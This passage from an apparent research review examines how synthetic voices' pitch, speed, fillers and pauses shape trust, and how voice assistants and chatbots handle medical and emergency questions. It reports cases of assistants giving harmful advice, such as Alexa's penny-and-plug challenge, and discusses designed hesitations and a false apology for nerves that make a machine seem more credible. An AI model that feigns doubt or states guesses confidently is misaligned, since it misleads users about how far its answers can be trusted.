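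In Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues' experiment, higher voices got better ratings, by about one point for every 50 hertz. But most of the female voices were much higher than the male ones, and the researchers left sex out of their analysis to keep it simple. The result could therefore mean that people trust higher voices, that they trust women's voices, or that they happened to like these particular speakers.

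It also seems to conflict with the older finding by Apple and colleagues that listeners judged higher-pitched men less truthful. The two findings may concern different kinds of trust. Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues suggest that high pitch conveys warmth, while deeper voices may convey competence. Someone who asks an assistant about a drug dose presumably cares more about its competence than its warmth.

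*The Sound of Persuasion*, by far the largest experiment on the subject, found that the gender of an AI agent's voice made no meaningful difference to how persuasive it was. The agents spoke by telephone with about 4,300 American adults and tried to change their views on a political topic. The researchers randomly gave each agent a male or female voice and used the same prompt for both. This avoided a problem in research on human speakers, where men and women may differ in their arguments as well as their voices.

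If about half of the people heard each voice, the experiment could have detected a difference of less than a tenth of a standard deviation, which is small for persuasion research. It is therefore good evidence that the voice's gender has little effect on average, at least on political opinions. It doesn't rule out opposite effects on particular topics or listeners. Political opinions also mostly don't have a right answer that would show whether people were misled.

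Pias, Freel and colleagues (2024), in *Building Trust Through Voice*, got a similar result with product reviews. They asked 335 people to imagine checking reviews with a voice assistant that sounded male or female, young or middle-aged, and positive, neutral or negative in tone. Gender and age had no detectable effect on how much people trusted the assistant. Tone affected trust indirectly. People found a sad or frustrated voice less attractive than a neutral or cheerful one, and those who found the voice attractive also trusted the assistant more.

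### Extroverted voices and vaccine misinformation

People can like a lively voice without being convinced by it. In the vaccine experiment that NJIT describes, researchers made an assistant seem extroverted by raising its pitch, speaking rate and volume. A large majority of participants preferred the extroverted voices. The participants then heard the assistant give misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines.

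Of the 108 unvaccinated participants, 41 said afterwards that they would get vaccinated, and 25 of those 41 had heard an assistant whose personality resembled their own. S. Shyam Sundar, one of the researchers, had expected people to believe misinformation more when it came from a similar voice. He suggests that they instead listened more carefully and noticed the attempt to persuade them.

Similarity may not explain all the changes of mind. NJIT also reports that 50 percent of the unvaccinated people with a matching assistant changed their minds. If those are the same 25 people, about 50 heard a matching voice, and 16 of the other 58, or 28 percent, changed their minds without one. Those 16 may have reacted against poor arguments or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Sundar says the experiment needs repeating before anyone applies the findings.

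Even if the result holds up, it concerns how well a voice matches the listener. The same extroverted voice would match some listeners and not others, so the result isn't evidence that high, fast speech makes people more sceptical.

### Liking, choices and false advice

Speed and pitch in synthetic voices mostly affect how much people like the voice, as seen in the preference for moderate speed, the appeal of lively intonation, and the ratings of confident and extroverted voices. The evidence that they affect choices is weaker. The telephone interviewers were human and chose their own speeds, and the permission experiment found a shift only after the researchers regrouped their data.

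The Mandarin and vaccine experiments gave conflicting results on false information. Both changed several features of the voice at once, and neither required people to do anything risky. None of the experiments discussed here changed only the speed or only the pitch of a synthetic voice and then counted how often people acted on wrong advice. Smith and Shaffer's experiment comes closest, though it used human speech and weak arguments. It gives some reason to avoid fast speech when an answer needs thought.

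### What slow speech means in different languages

A designer can't assume that a cue will mean the same thing everywhere. The pattern that Goupil and colleagues found for certainty seems to be widely shared, but slow speech has several meanings. In Apple and colleagues' experiment, it made men seem less truthful. More recently, Jonah Berger and Giovanni Luca Cascio Rizzo found that people who speak a little more slowly in social interactions seem more empathetic and are better liked, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Japanese speakers slow down when they use polite forms, and Catalan speakers do so when they ask a big favour or address a stranger.

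Pitch varies even more between languages. In Mandarin it distinguishes words, so a speaker can't vary it for effect as freely as an English speaker can. Results from Mandarin voices may therefore not apply to English ones, or vice versa. Accent also matters. White, Black and South Asian listeners in the UK all rated White human speakers higher than the other speakers.

Current speech models reproduce some of these human habits, such as slowing down to sound polite. In *Do AI Voices Learn Social Nuances?*, Rabin, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) had 22 synthetic voices from Google and OpenAI read the same 105-word passage in a "polite and formal" and a "casual and informal" manner, with no instructions about speed. All 11 Google voices and 8 of the 11 OpenAI voices were reliably slower when polite.

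One Google voice's average reading time rose from 32.7 seconds to 48.4, slowing its speech from about 193 words a minute to 130. This change was larger than the one that affected Smith and Shaffer's listeners. A company that asks only for a more casual assistant may therefore also get one that leaves people less time to think.

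## What do hesitations tell a listener, and can a machine use them truthfully?

Speech synthesis can now reproduce "um" and "uh" in addition to the speed and pitch of speech. Between people, a hesitation often means that the speaker is unsure, and listeners use it to decide how much to believe them. A machine's hesitations could give the same warning, but only if they come more often when the machine is likely to be wrong.

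### Pauses between people

People usually reply to each other within 200 to 300 milliseconds, according to Bögels and Kendrick (2015). Planning a sentence takes longer than that, so people must start preparing an answer while the other person is still talking. Even a one-second pause stands out because replies usually come so quickly.

Brennan and Williams (1995), in *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, tested how listeners interpret hesitations. They recorded speakers answering general-knowledge questions, asked them how strongly they felt they knew each answer, and tested whether they could recognise the right one. As in an earlier study by Smith and Clark, speakers' hesitations and intonation reflected how sure they felt. A second group then listened to the recordings and judged how well each speaker knew the answer.

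Listeners gave lower ratings to answers that came late or ended on a rising pitch. When the speaker gave no answer, a longer delay raised the ratings. Someone who pauses for a long time before saying "I don't know" may be close to remembering the answer, while someone who says it at once seems to have nothing to search for.

In a third experiment, Brennan and Williams edited the recordings so that the pause lasted either one second or five. The longer pause again lowered ratings for answers and raised them for non-answers. Filling the pause with "um" or "uh" instead of leaving it silent had the same effects.

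Listeners may have noticed the fillers only because the researchers asked them about certainty. Dinkar, Biancardi and Clavel (2021) raise this objection in *From local hesitations to global impressions of the listener* and use less artificial speech, from 892 film reviews that people had recorded for a website. About 4 percent of the words were "uh" or "um". The people who rated the reviewers' confidence were not told to listen for fillers.

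The reviewers tended to use fillers just before they first mentioned an actor, a director or a film. Fillers in that position seemed to have no effect on how confident the reviewers sounded. The same researchers had earlier found that fillers in general helped a program predict the confidence ratings. Listeners apparently notice fillers but make allowances when a speaker is about to introduce a new name.

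Hand gestures don't seem to make up for halting speech. Dolan (2025), in *Confident gestures fail to mask the uncertainty signaled by speech disfluencies*, describes two experiments in which Turkish speakers watched videos of people giving directions. In the first, 42 people rated natural recordings. In the second, 43 people rated an actress who spoke fluently or stumbled at scripted points while she drew shapes in the air, beat time with her hands or kept them still. Both groups rated disfluent speakers as less knowledgeable, and gestures made no reliable difference. The word "confident" in the title is slightly imprecise, since the gestures in the second experiment were descriptive or rhythmic. If the result extends to robots, gesturing won't make a robot that speaks disfluently seem more knowledgeable.

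### Adding an "uh" to a synthetic voice

Synthetic speech lets researchers move an "uh" around a sentence without asking an actor to fake it. In *Where's the uh, hesitation?*, Kirkland, Lameris and colleagues (2022) trained a voice on a man's unscripted talk and had it speak eight sentences that began with "I think". They made 216 clips by varying each sentence's speed and pitch, with three levels of each, and placing an "uh" at the start, in the middle or nowhere. They analysed ratings from 34 listeners, who moved a slider between "very hesitant" and "very confident".

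The voice sounded most confident when it was fast, low and free of fillers, and least confident when it was slow and high with an "uh" in mid-sentence, as in "I think that's the more uh, accurate version". An "uh" at the start reduced how confident the voice sounded less than one in the middle did. Fillers had a larger effect than pitch or speed, but this comparison may understate the effect of speed, because the fast clips were only about 19 percent faster than the slow ones, a much smaller difference than in the experiment by Apple and colleagues.

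These sentences were opinions with no right answer, and nobody had to act on them. *Pardon my disfluency* (Kirkland, Gustafson and Székely, 2023) used material somewhat closer to advice. In synthetic clips of 30 to 40 seconds, a speaker explained a scientific idea or taught an outdoor skill such as building a shelter. The speaker repeated four or eight words, with or without an "um" between the repetitions.

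Twenty listeners rated the speaker as less competent and less confident with eight repetitions than with four. Unusual repetitions, such as "in, in this lecture", lowered these ratings more than common ones, such as "the, the". Adding "um" lowered ratings of confidence, and listeners also said they would rely less on the speaker to teach them something new. The experiment does not show whether hesitation would have kept anyone from following bad instructions, because listeners only said what they would do and the instructions contained no planted errors.

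In a second experiment, half of 32 listeners heard the voice briefly apologise for being nervous. They rated its general competence from one to seven:

| Delivery | No apology | Apology for nerves |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 5.69 | 5.13 |
| Four repetitions | 4.69 | 5.19 |
| Eight repetitions, common kinds | 4.13 | 4.63 |
| Eight repetitions, unusual kinds | 3.38 | 4.81 |

The worst delivery lowered the speaker's score by 2.31 points without the apology but by only 0.32 points with it, a drop that was no longer statistically reliable. The apology blamed nervousness, which a text-to-speech program doesn't feel, so a false excuse removed most of the penalty. The groups were small, but the result gives some reason to doubt that people will treat a machine's stumbles as a warning.

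Hesitation does not always lower people's opinion of a machine. In Jacka, Peña and colleagues' *Talking to...uh...um...Machines* (2025), people and a synthetic voice took turns naming and finding pictures on a grid. The researchers analysed ratings from 56 people, who judged the voice's competence and dependability before and after the task. Ratings fell among those who heard a fluent voice and held steady among those who heard one that began with "uh" or "um".

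Jacka and colleagues suggest that hesitation suited a game in which neither side could see the whole grid. Placing the fillers at the start may also have helped, since Kirkland and colleagues had found them less harmful there. A designer can't assume that an "um" will make people more careful, and in some settings it may make them think better of the machine.

### When "um" sounds like "no"

People also hesitate before saying something unwelcome. If a friend replies to an invitation with "um, I'll tell you later", many people take it as a refusal. Chen and Yao (2026), in *To 'errr' is robot*, tested whether a robot's hesitations have the same effect. They showed 63 people videos in which a humanoid robot answered someone's requests and questions, sometimes fluently and sometimes with hesitations, and tested their memory of the conversations. The viewers were more likely to remember a hesitant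 reply as a rejection.

Another 59 people heard the same conversations presented as exchanges between two humans, and showed the same bias. Chen and Yao found no difference in its size between the groups, though with about 60 people in each, they could have missed a modest one. If an assistant says "um, you could take the later train", a listener may therefore think it advised against the train, when it paused only because its connection to the timetable was slow.

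Hedges such as "maybe" and "I think" are similarly ambiguous, because people use them to be polite as well as to express doubt. *Teaching robots linguistic hedges and discourse markers* (Steele, 2014) describes a Carnegie Mellon University experiment in which a helper told novice bakers how to make cupcakes. In some videos, the researchers replaced the human helper's image with a robot and kept the soundtrack. Viewers found both human and robot helpers more likeable and less controlling when the helpers used either hedges or discourse markers such as "you know", "well" and "uhm". Using both together did not improve the ratings further.

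The robots gained more from softening their advice than the humans did, perhaps because viewers didn't expect a robot to talk that way. But the viewers only rated the helpers and didn't bake the cupcakes themselves, so the study doesn't show whether people are more likely to follow softer advice. Susan Fussell, one of the researchers, noted that people use softening phrases "even when they know exactly". A robot that copied this habit would say "maybe" about instructions that were certainly correct, and its users would soon have no reason to take "maybe" as a warning.

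### What an informative pause is worth

Suppose an assistant is right 80 percent of the time. It hesitates on 10 percent of its right answers and 60 percent of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the totals are:

| Delivery | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 8 | 12 | 40% |
| Fluent | 72 | 8 | 90% |

The figure for hesitant answers comes from dividing the right hesitant answers by all the hesitant ones:

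$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{hesitant}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.08}{0.20} = 0.4$$

A listener who looks up the 20 hesitant answers and accepts the others will act on 8 wrong answers instead of 20. Eight of her 20 checks will be unnecessary, but checking all 20 still seems worthwhile if a mistake could hurt her.

Suppose the designer instead puts pauses into 20 of the 100 answers at random, to make the assistant sound human. On average, 16 of the hesitant answers will be right and 4 wrong, while 64 of the fluent ones will be right and 16 wrong, so both kinds are right 80 percent of the time. The listener checks as many answers as before but now acts on 16 wrong ones. If she still assumes that fluent answers are right 90 percent of the time, she expects one in ten to be wrong when the actual rate is one in five. The fake pauses encourage this overtrust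 by making the fluent answers seem safer than they are.

The meaning of a pause also depends on how accurate the assistant is. If it were right 95 percent of the time and six times as likely to hesitate on a wrong answer as on a right one, 76 percent of its hesitant answers would still be right. A listener who rejected every hesitant answer would usually be rejecting a correct one.

To benefit from a machine's hesitations, a listener also needs something better than its answer to rely on. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people accepted an AI's recommendations more often when it displayed high confidence than when it displayed low confidence. Their decisions did not improve, because the cases that were difficult for the AI were also difficult for them. The same review reports that verbal hedging made users accept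 fewer answers without making the users more accurate. They seem to have become warier of the AI in general, which is roughly the effect that random pauses would have.

### Does the machine have any doubt to express?

The example assumed an assistant that hesitates more when it is wrong. No published study appears to have tested whether a speech model's pauses, fillers or intonation indicate its mistakes. Research on related questions suggests some of the obstacles.

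One obstacle is that a language model's confidence is often a poor guide to whether its answer is right. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) cites a test of short factual questions in which every model's stated confidence exceeded its accuracy. It attributes this to scoring that counts answers only as right or wrong, which rewards guessing over saying "I don't know". It also cites research in which leading models produced false or unsupported content in 23.4 percent of medical reasoning tasks, while still expressing high confidence.

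An overconfident model could still hesitate usefully, as long as its confidence was lower for wrong answers than for right ones. A model with 99 percent confidence in its right answers and 90 percent in its wrong ones would be far too confident, but a designer could still have it pause whenever its confidence fell below 95 percent.

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports that one model in everyday use fails even this test. The model, which runs on the user's own device, gave an average confidence of 98.8 out of 100 on factual questions. To check whether the small differences in confidence meant anything, the researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is chance, and the model scored 0.47. The hesitations in the worked example would score 0.75. If a voice turned this model's stated confidence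 into pauses, the pauses would in effect be random.

A model small enough for a personal device is not a good guide to the strongest models. Besides using a model's stated confidence, developers can ask it the same question several times and see whether its answers agree. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026) examines how to estimate uncertainty in language models that take in audio. After measuring a model's uncertainty, developers would still have to make the voice express it.

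*MetaFaith* (2025) includes a prompt instructing a text model to use fillers such as "uh" only when they match its actual confidence. This can help only if the model can estimate its confidence with some accuracy.

*Voicing Uncertainty* (2024) describes an experiment with temperature forecasts, where the uncertainty came from the forecast and not from the machine's estimate of its own reliability. The researchers slowed the synthetic voice, put pauses around phrases such as "could potentially", and slightly lowered the pitch of key words. Lowering the pitch may have worked against the other changes, since Kirkland and colleagues found that a lower pitch makes a synthetic voice sound more confident.

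Other work has different goals. *Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition* (2026) is about detecting hesitancy in people, from signs such as slow replies, rising pitch at the end of a sentence and unsteady volume. *Beyond Naturalness* (2026) tests whether automatic judges of synthetic speech detect misplaced stress or breaks, unsuitable speed or the wrong emotion. A judge could detect all of these faults and still approve a voice that states a guess as if it were a fact.

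Models that learn to talk from recordings of people may hesitate without anyone asking them to. They would presumably learn to say "um" where people do, such as before an unfamiliar name, so one might hesitate before a name it knows and then give the wrong answer to a sum without pausing. Its hesitations could still be somewhat informative if questions that are hard for people are often hard for models, but nobody seems to have measured this.

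### Silence while a machine thinks

Machines also have real reasons to pause, because models that reason before answering can take many seconds. A person who answers late sounds less certain, but a delay can make a text chatbot's answer seem more thoughtful. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people used a chatbot that started to reply after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. Those who waited 2 seconds found the answers less thoughtful than those who waited longer did. Many participants took the delay for deliberation, though some who waited longer grew frustrated or began to doubt the system.

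In everyday use, this benefit is hard to find. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, analysed 324,029 conversations on a French government website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. Answers slowed by congestion won no detectable extra votes. The way an answer appeared mattered much more. The same stored text won 57 percent of the votes that picked a winner when it appeared gradually, but 29 percent when it appeared all at once, and voters more often called the all-at-once version incorrect.

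Findings conflict on whether slow responses make people rely on an algorithm more or less. Chen and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Efendić and colleagues in which people relied less on an algorithm when its predictions came slowly, apparently because people think prediction is easy for an algorithm. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear You in Silence*, cite another experiment in which slower responses made people follow an accurate algorithm more. In their own study of 50 people using a text chatbot, well-timed silences during career advice increased users' emotional trust in the chatbot but not their trust in its competence.

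These chatbots all answered in writing. Twenty seconds of silence on the telephone would probably make people think the line had gone dead, so spoken systems have a greater need to fill the gap.

### Is a humanlike "um" deceptive?

*Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (Ao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Meta that fills the silence with short remarks about the task while its main model reasons. A much smaller model produces a sentence about the user's request, then adds others when the reasoning reaches a milestone or the silence goes on too long. Once the answer is ready, the system cancels any remarks it hasn't started speaking. In tests, this greatly reduced silence and left accuracy about the same.

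None of these remarks depends on whether the model is in doubt. The first comes after every question, before the reasoning starts, so it carries no information about the answer. The number of later remarks does reflect how long the model took, so it might be a rough sign of difficulty. A listener who took the remarks as signs of uncertainty, as she might with a person, would be guessing.

The case against humanlike fillers is that they imitate a state of mind the machine isn't in. Jacka and colleagues warn that disfluencies which artificially raise a system's credibility could undermine people's autonomy in areas such as healthcare and finance. Telling people they are talking to a machine may not solve this problem. Chen and Yao's participants could see that the speaker was a robot but still interpreted its hesitations much as they would a person's.

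Defenders of fillers reply that "um" helps listeners whatever its cause. It shows that the speaker hasn't finished, so the listener knows to wait. It may also help her follow what comes next. Barr and Seyfeddinipur (2010), in *The role of fillers in listener attributions for speaker disfluency*, tracked people's mouse movements as they looked for the picture a speaker was describing. After an "um", people expected the speaker to mention something new, more strongly than when a noise replaced the "um". The worry about credibility may also be exaggerated in some settings. In *Behavioral and Symbolic Fillers as Delay Mitigation for Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025), a virtual-reality character seemed more natural when it covered delays with humanlike behaviour, but no more competent or assured.

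The two sides are partly talking about different pauses. A filler that covers a real delay is truthful about the delay, even though a listener may wrongly hear doubt in it. A pause that a designer adds to a finished answer can't be defended this way, because there is no delay to cover, and the apology for nerves was untrue. Assistants can avoid much of the confusion by using words. An "um" could mean either "I'm still checking the timetable" or "I'm not sure this train runs on Sundays", but a listener can't easily mistake one of those sentences for the other. The second sentence is useful only if the assistant says it mainly when its answer is likely to be wrong.

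## What happens when a voice assistant gives safety-critical guidance?

A sign that an answer may be wrong matters most when someone is about to take a second dose of medicine or is helping a person who has collapsed. The first widely used voice assistants had a more basic problem, because they often misheard questions in these situations or answered a different one.

### Acting on answers from Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant

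*Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information* (Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues, 2018) is the most detailed study of what people do with assistants' medical answers. In the winter of 2017–18, 54 adults asked Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant about medical problems. With each assistant, participants worked on two medication problems and one emergency. They asked questions in their own words for up to five minutes, then said what they would do. A doctor and a pharmacist rated the worst harm each action could cause.

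Participants settled on an action in 168 of 394 tasks. Of those actions, 49 could have caused harm, including 27 that could have killed someone. In one task, the participant was taking the opioid painkiller OxyContin for back pain and wanted to know how many drinks were safe that evening. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m., and the participant concluded that drinking was fine until then. Another participant asked about a man who had clutched his chest and fallen down. Siri misheard, so the participant asked again without mentioning the chest. After reading some web pages about falls, the participant decided to keep the man still and check for bleeding.

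| | Siri | Google Assistant | Alexa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 129 | 129 | 136 |
| No action chosen | 29 | 72 | 125 |
| Safe action | 73 | 37 | 9 |
| Potentially harmful action | 27 | 20 | 2 |
| Potentially fatal (included in the row above) | 18 | 7 | 2 |
| Typical trust rating (out of 7) | 6 | 4 | 1 |

People trusted Siri most, and it led to the highest number of dangerous actions but also the highest number of safe ones. When people settled on an action, it was potentially harmful 27 percent of the time with Siri and 35 percent with Google Assistant. Their trust therefore matched the assistants' usefulness fairly well, but given these rates of potential harm, it was still too high for medical questions.

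Siri's voice probably had little to do with its advantage. Participants said they trusted Siri because its screen showed what it had heard and gave them several websites to choose from, while the other two assistants had no screen. The typical participant was certain they were talking to a computer, so the results don't depend on people mistaking the assistants for humans. The team analysed 44 harmful cases and blamed the assistant alone for 13, the user alone for 20 and both for 11. Speech did cause some of the problems. The assistants misheard some questions, and one correct answer was too long to follow by ear.

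Bickmore and colleagues deliberately wrote problems that were too hard for the assistants and rated the worst case, so their figures don't show how often everyday questions led to harm. *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* cites other audits from those years, with error rates from 8 to 86 percent depending on the health topic.

### The penny and the plug

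In December 2021 a ten-year-old American girl who had been doing physical challenges from a teacher on YouTube asked Alexa for a challenge. According to The Daily Beast's *Amazon's Alexa Tells 10-Year-Old to Touch Plug With Penny*, Alexa told her to push a phone charger halfway into a wall outlet and touch a penny to the exposed prongs. The stunt had spread on TikTok the year before and can cause violent shocks and fires. Her mother posted the answer on Twitter, and Amazon said it would stop Alexa from suggesting the challenge again.

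Tom's Guide's *Alexa tells 10-year-old to touch penny to outlet* quotes Alexa's answer, which began "Here's something I found on the web" and named the site. Alexa therefore disclosed that the words were someone else's, but a child may not understand that this makes the answer less reliable than a weather forecast in the same voice from the same speaker.

*VoxSafeBench* (2026), a set of tests for current speech models, includes requests that are harmless in themselves but can only be answered well if the model detects that a child is speaking. In one example, a child asks how to replace a ceiling light bulb. A transcript would give no hint of danger, so the model has to detect the risk from the sound of the voice.

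### Asking for help with CPR

Assistants have also failed by giving no useful advice. In February 2023, Murk, Goralnick and colleagues asked Alexa, Siri, Google Assistant and Microsoft's Cortana eight spoken questions about cardiopulmonary resuscitation (*Quality of Layperson CPR Instructions From Artificial Intelligence Voice Assistants*, 2023). Cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) is the chest compressions, sometimes with breaths, that keep blood moving when the heart has stopped.

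Of the 32 answers, 19 were related to CPR, and only nine suggested calling the emergency services. Eleven contained instructions, but only four of those gave them aloud. The other seven showed them as text, which is little use to someone giving chest compressions. ChatGPT, which the researchers tested in writing, gave relevant information for all eight questions and instructions for six.

The danger here was delay. Overtrust was unlikely, because few people would act on an answer that had nothing to do with CPR. Murk and colleagues advise bystanders to call the emergency services before trying an assistant.

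### Newer systems make less obvious mistakes

Language models answer far more questions than older voice assistants did, and their mistakes are harder to notice. Anyone might doubt Siri when it sets an alarm called "chronic back pain", but a fluent paragraph that wrongly recommends waiting two days for an appointment doesn't prompt the same doubt.

Most of the evidence on newer systems comes from written answers. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians judged 888 replies from four chatbots to questions about internal medicine, women's health and children's health. They found 5 percent of Claude's answers unsafe, and 13 percent of GPT-4o's and Llama's. Their developers have since replaced these models with much stronger ones.

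Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York more recently tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched at the start of 2026. They wrote 60 cases and varied the context of each in 16 ways, according to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026). In 52 percent of the true emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. Michigan Public's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) reports that the chatbot did well on textbook emergencies but failed to send a patient with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood, to the emergency department.

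The chatbot was also nearly 12 times more likely to play down symptoms if the patient said a friend thought they weren't serious, according to Medical Brief. OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product. That may well be true, since people can add details and ask follow-up questions, but conversation doesn't reliably help. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes a University of Oxford trial in which almost 1,300 people talked through written cases with earlier chatbots. Participants identified the right action only about 44 percent of the time, and the same chatbots did better when the researchers gave them the cases directly.

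In some of the Mount Sinai cases, the chatbot's explanation included the warning signs but its recommendation did not reflect them. Speech could make this fault worse, because a listener is less likely than a reader to notice the mismatch.

### The same model, spoken to

A model may also be less accurate in voice than in text. In *Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations*, Kim, Jagdagdorj and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's gpt-realtime, a model for spoken conversation, 500 medical exam questions in both audio and text. Its accuracy was 3.4 percentage points lower in audio, or about 17 more wrong answers. The gap was 5.1 points when each question began with a frightened remark such as "I'm really scared about this", but the increase could be due to chance.

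These losses are small, but they occur in speech, where people have the most trouble checking an answer. Given the earlier finding that people judged false answers more credible when they heard them, a spoken answer could be both slightly worse and slightly more convincing. Nobody has yet measured both effects in one system.

Voice modes have some safeguards. When NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked for radio segments promoting five false health claims, ChatGPT Voice refused all five and Google's Gemini Live refused four. But these refusals don't show that the assistants would answer a worried parent's question correctly. No published audit appears to have tested the newest full-duplex voices on emergencies and medication the way Bickmore and colleagues tested Siri.

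### AI on the emergency line

Emergency call centres in the United States have begun to use AI, mostly for less urgent work. *Survey* (Carey, 2026) covers 740 people who work in emergency communications and reports that 42 percent of centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI. Respondents thought AI should start with routine jobs such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls.

Some of these systems already talk to the public. An AI call taker named AVA at Lake County 911 in Indiana handled more than 35,000 calls within months, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* (2026). Salt Lake Valley's centre scheduled a similar assistant for December 4, 2026. It will answer only the non-emergency line, and trained dispatchers will still answer 911 calls, according to KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line*.

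New Orleans uses AI on 911 calls only under narrow conditions, according to TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026). Every human call-taker must be busy, and the caller must be within about 200 metres of a crash that someone has already reported. The system then checks whether the call is about the same crash. If so, it can give an update. Otherwise, it passes the call to a person.

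These limits keep the AI away from most life-and-death advice, as long as someone sorts the calls correctly. A person who calls the non-emergency line about an odd pain in his arm has sorted his own call, and may have done so wrongly. In New Orleans the software sorts the calls, and the dangerous mistake would be to tell a caller who is reporting something else that help is on its way to a crash.

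### Coaching a bystander

A system called ChatCPR is closer to giving emergency instructions. UC San Diego's *AI-Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation* reports that researchers first tested general-purpose models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, on simulated emergencies. The models covered an average of 90 percent of the basic steps, such as where to press and how fast, and 70 percent of the more advanced ones, such as letting the chest rise fully between compressions.

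The team then built ChatCPR from dispatchers' training materials and compared it with human dispatchers on 12 recorded 911 calls. ChatCPR covered 100 percent of the basic steps and 99 percent of the advanced steps, while the dispatchers covered 85 percent of the basic steps and 63 percent of the advanced ones.

This is a large difference, but the checklist measured only what the instructions contained. No bystander was there to follow ChatCPR's instructions, whereas a dispatcher may have left out a step because the caller was sobbing or could not manage the previous one. The developers want assistants such as Siri to give this coaching aloud. In the interview *ChatCPR*, they say they don't yet know, for example, how panicked people would deal with an AI coach or whether it would work with children screaming in the background.

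How safety-critical guidance is spoken may matter as much as what it says. *Reducing cognitive load in dispatcher-assisted CPR*, a simulation with university students without medical training, reports that phrases such as "keep going", spoken when the dispatcher would otherwise have been silent, seemed to stop novices from giving up. A persuasive voice could save a life in this setting, because the most likely failure is that the bystander stops.

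Too much caution can also do harm. *Establishing AI-driven evaluation standards and human-in-the-loop guidance for digital first aid education* raises the possibility that a commercial model would give a general disclaimer instead of telling a bystander what to do. The review *Large Language Models in Cardiology* describes a different problem with an older chatbot, Microsoft's Bing, which didn't ask for the address in five of ten attempts when it played the dispatcher for a caller who wasn't sure whether the victim was breathing.

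### When following advice pays

Whether a listener should follow advice depends on how likely it is to be right and on what she would do without it. Suppose that following right advice leaves her better off by an amount B than ignoring it would, and that following wrong advice leaves her worse off by C. If the chance that the advice is right is p, following it pays on average when

$$pB > (1-p)C, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

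If a wrong drug dose would do three times as much harm as a right one would do good, the advice is worth following only if it is right more than 75 percent of the time. The threshold is much lower for a bystander who would otherwise do nothing for a person in cardiac arrest, because the patient will very probably die without help and clumsy compressions can't make things much worse. Murk and colleagues cite evidence that survival is two to four times as high when a bystander performs CPR. If the benefit of right advice is nine times the harm of wrong advice, following it is better than doing nothing as long as it is right more than 10 percent of the time.

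The same reasoning applies to the voice. Suppose a commanding voice raises the share of people who follow right advice by r percentage points and the share who follow wrong advice by w points. It does more good than harm when

$$p > \frac{wC}{rB + wC}$$

This threshold is the same as before if the voice increases the following of right and wrong advice equally, and higher if it mainly increases the following of wrong advice. In the hypothetical comparison near the start, the more persuasive voice increased the following of right advice by 10 points and of wrong advice by 30, so w was three times r.

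| Stakes | Voice adds equally to both | Voice adds three times as much to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice costs three times what right advice gains | 75% | 90% |
| Cost and gain are equal | 50% | 75% |
| Right advice gains nine times what wrong advice costs | 10% | 25% |

If an assistant is right 80 percent of the time, a commanding voice would help the bystander in either column. For the question about the dose, the same voice would help slightly in the first column and do harm in the second, so no single tone suits everything an assistant might have to say.

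The physicians' review of chatbot answers allows a rough estimate of when real systems' advice is worth following. If only unsafe answers count as wrong, Claude's advice was worth following unless the harm from a wrong answer would be more than 19 times the benefit of a right one. For Llama, the figure was about 7. But the physicians also found less serious problems, and judged 21.6 percent of Claude's answers and 43.2 percent of Llama's problematic in some way. If all of these count as wrong, the figures drop to 3.6 and 1.3.

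B also depends on what other help is available. A bystander who can reach a dispatcher gains much less from a phone assistant than one who can't, and she loses time if she tries the assistant first.

### One emergency, two thresholds

The stakes can differ between two sentences in the same answer. A voice assistant can tell a caller to "push hard on the centre of his chest" with fairly low confidence. It should be very confident before saying "you don't need an ambulance", because someone may die if that advice is wrong, while being right only saves an unnecessary trip.

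Suppose 100 people describe their symptoms to an assistant, and two of them are in danger. The assistant correctly tells the other 98 to wait, but it also tells one of the two in danger to wait. Its advice to wait is right 98 times out of 99, or about 99 percent of the time. If a missed emergency is 500 times as bad as a needless trip, that advice would have to be right about 99.8 percent of the time to be worth following. An assistant could therefore be accurate by ordinary standards and still do harm by sounding reassuring.

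Users would have trouble learning this from experience. Nearly everyone who followed the advice to wait would find it had been correct and have a little more reason to follow it next time.

### Warning voices in aircraft and cars

Engineers have long designed voices to make people act at once. An airliner's ground-proximity warning system monitors the aircraft's height and descent, and plays a recorded command to "pull up" if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The low threshold for warning and the commanding tone are justified because an unnecessary climb wastes some fuel, while a missed warning can kill everyone on board.

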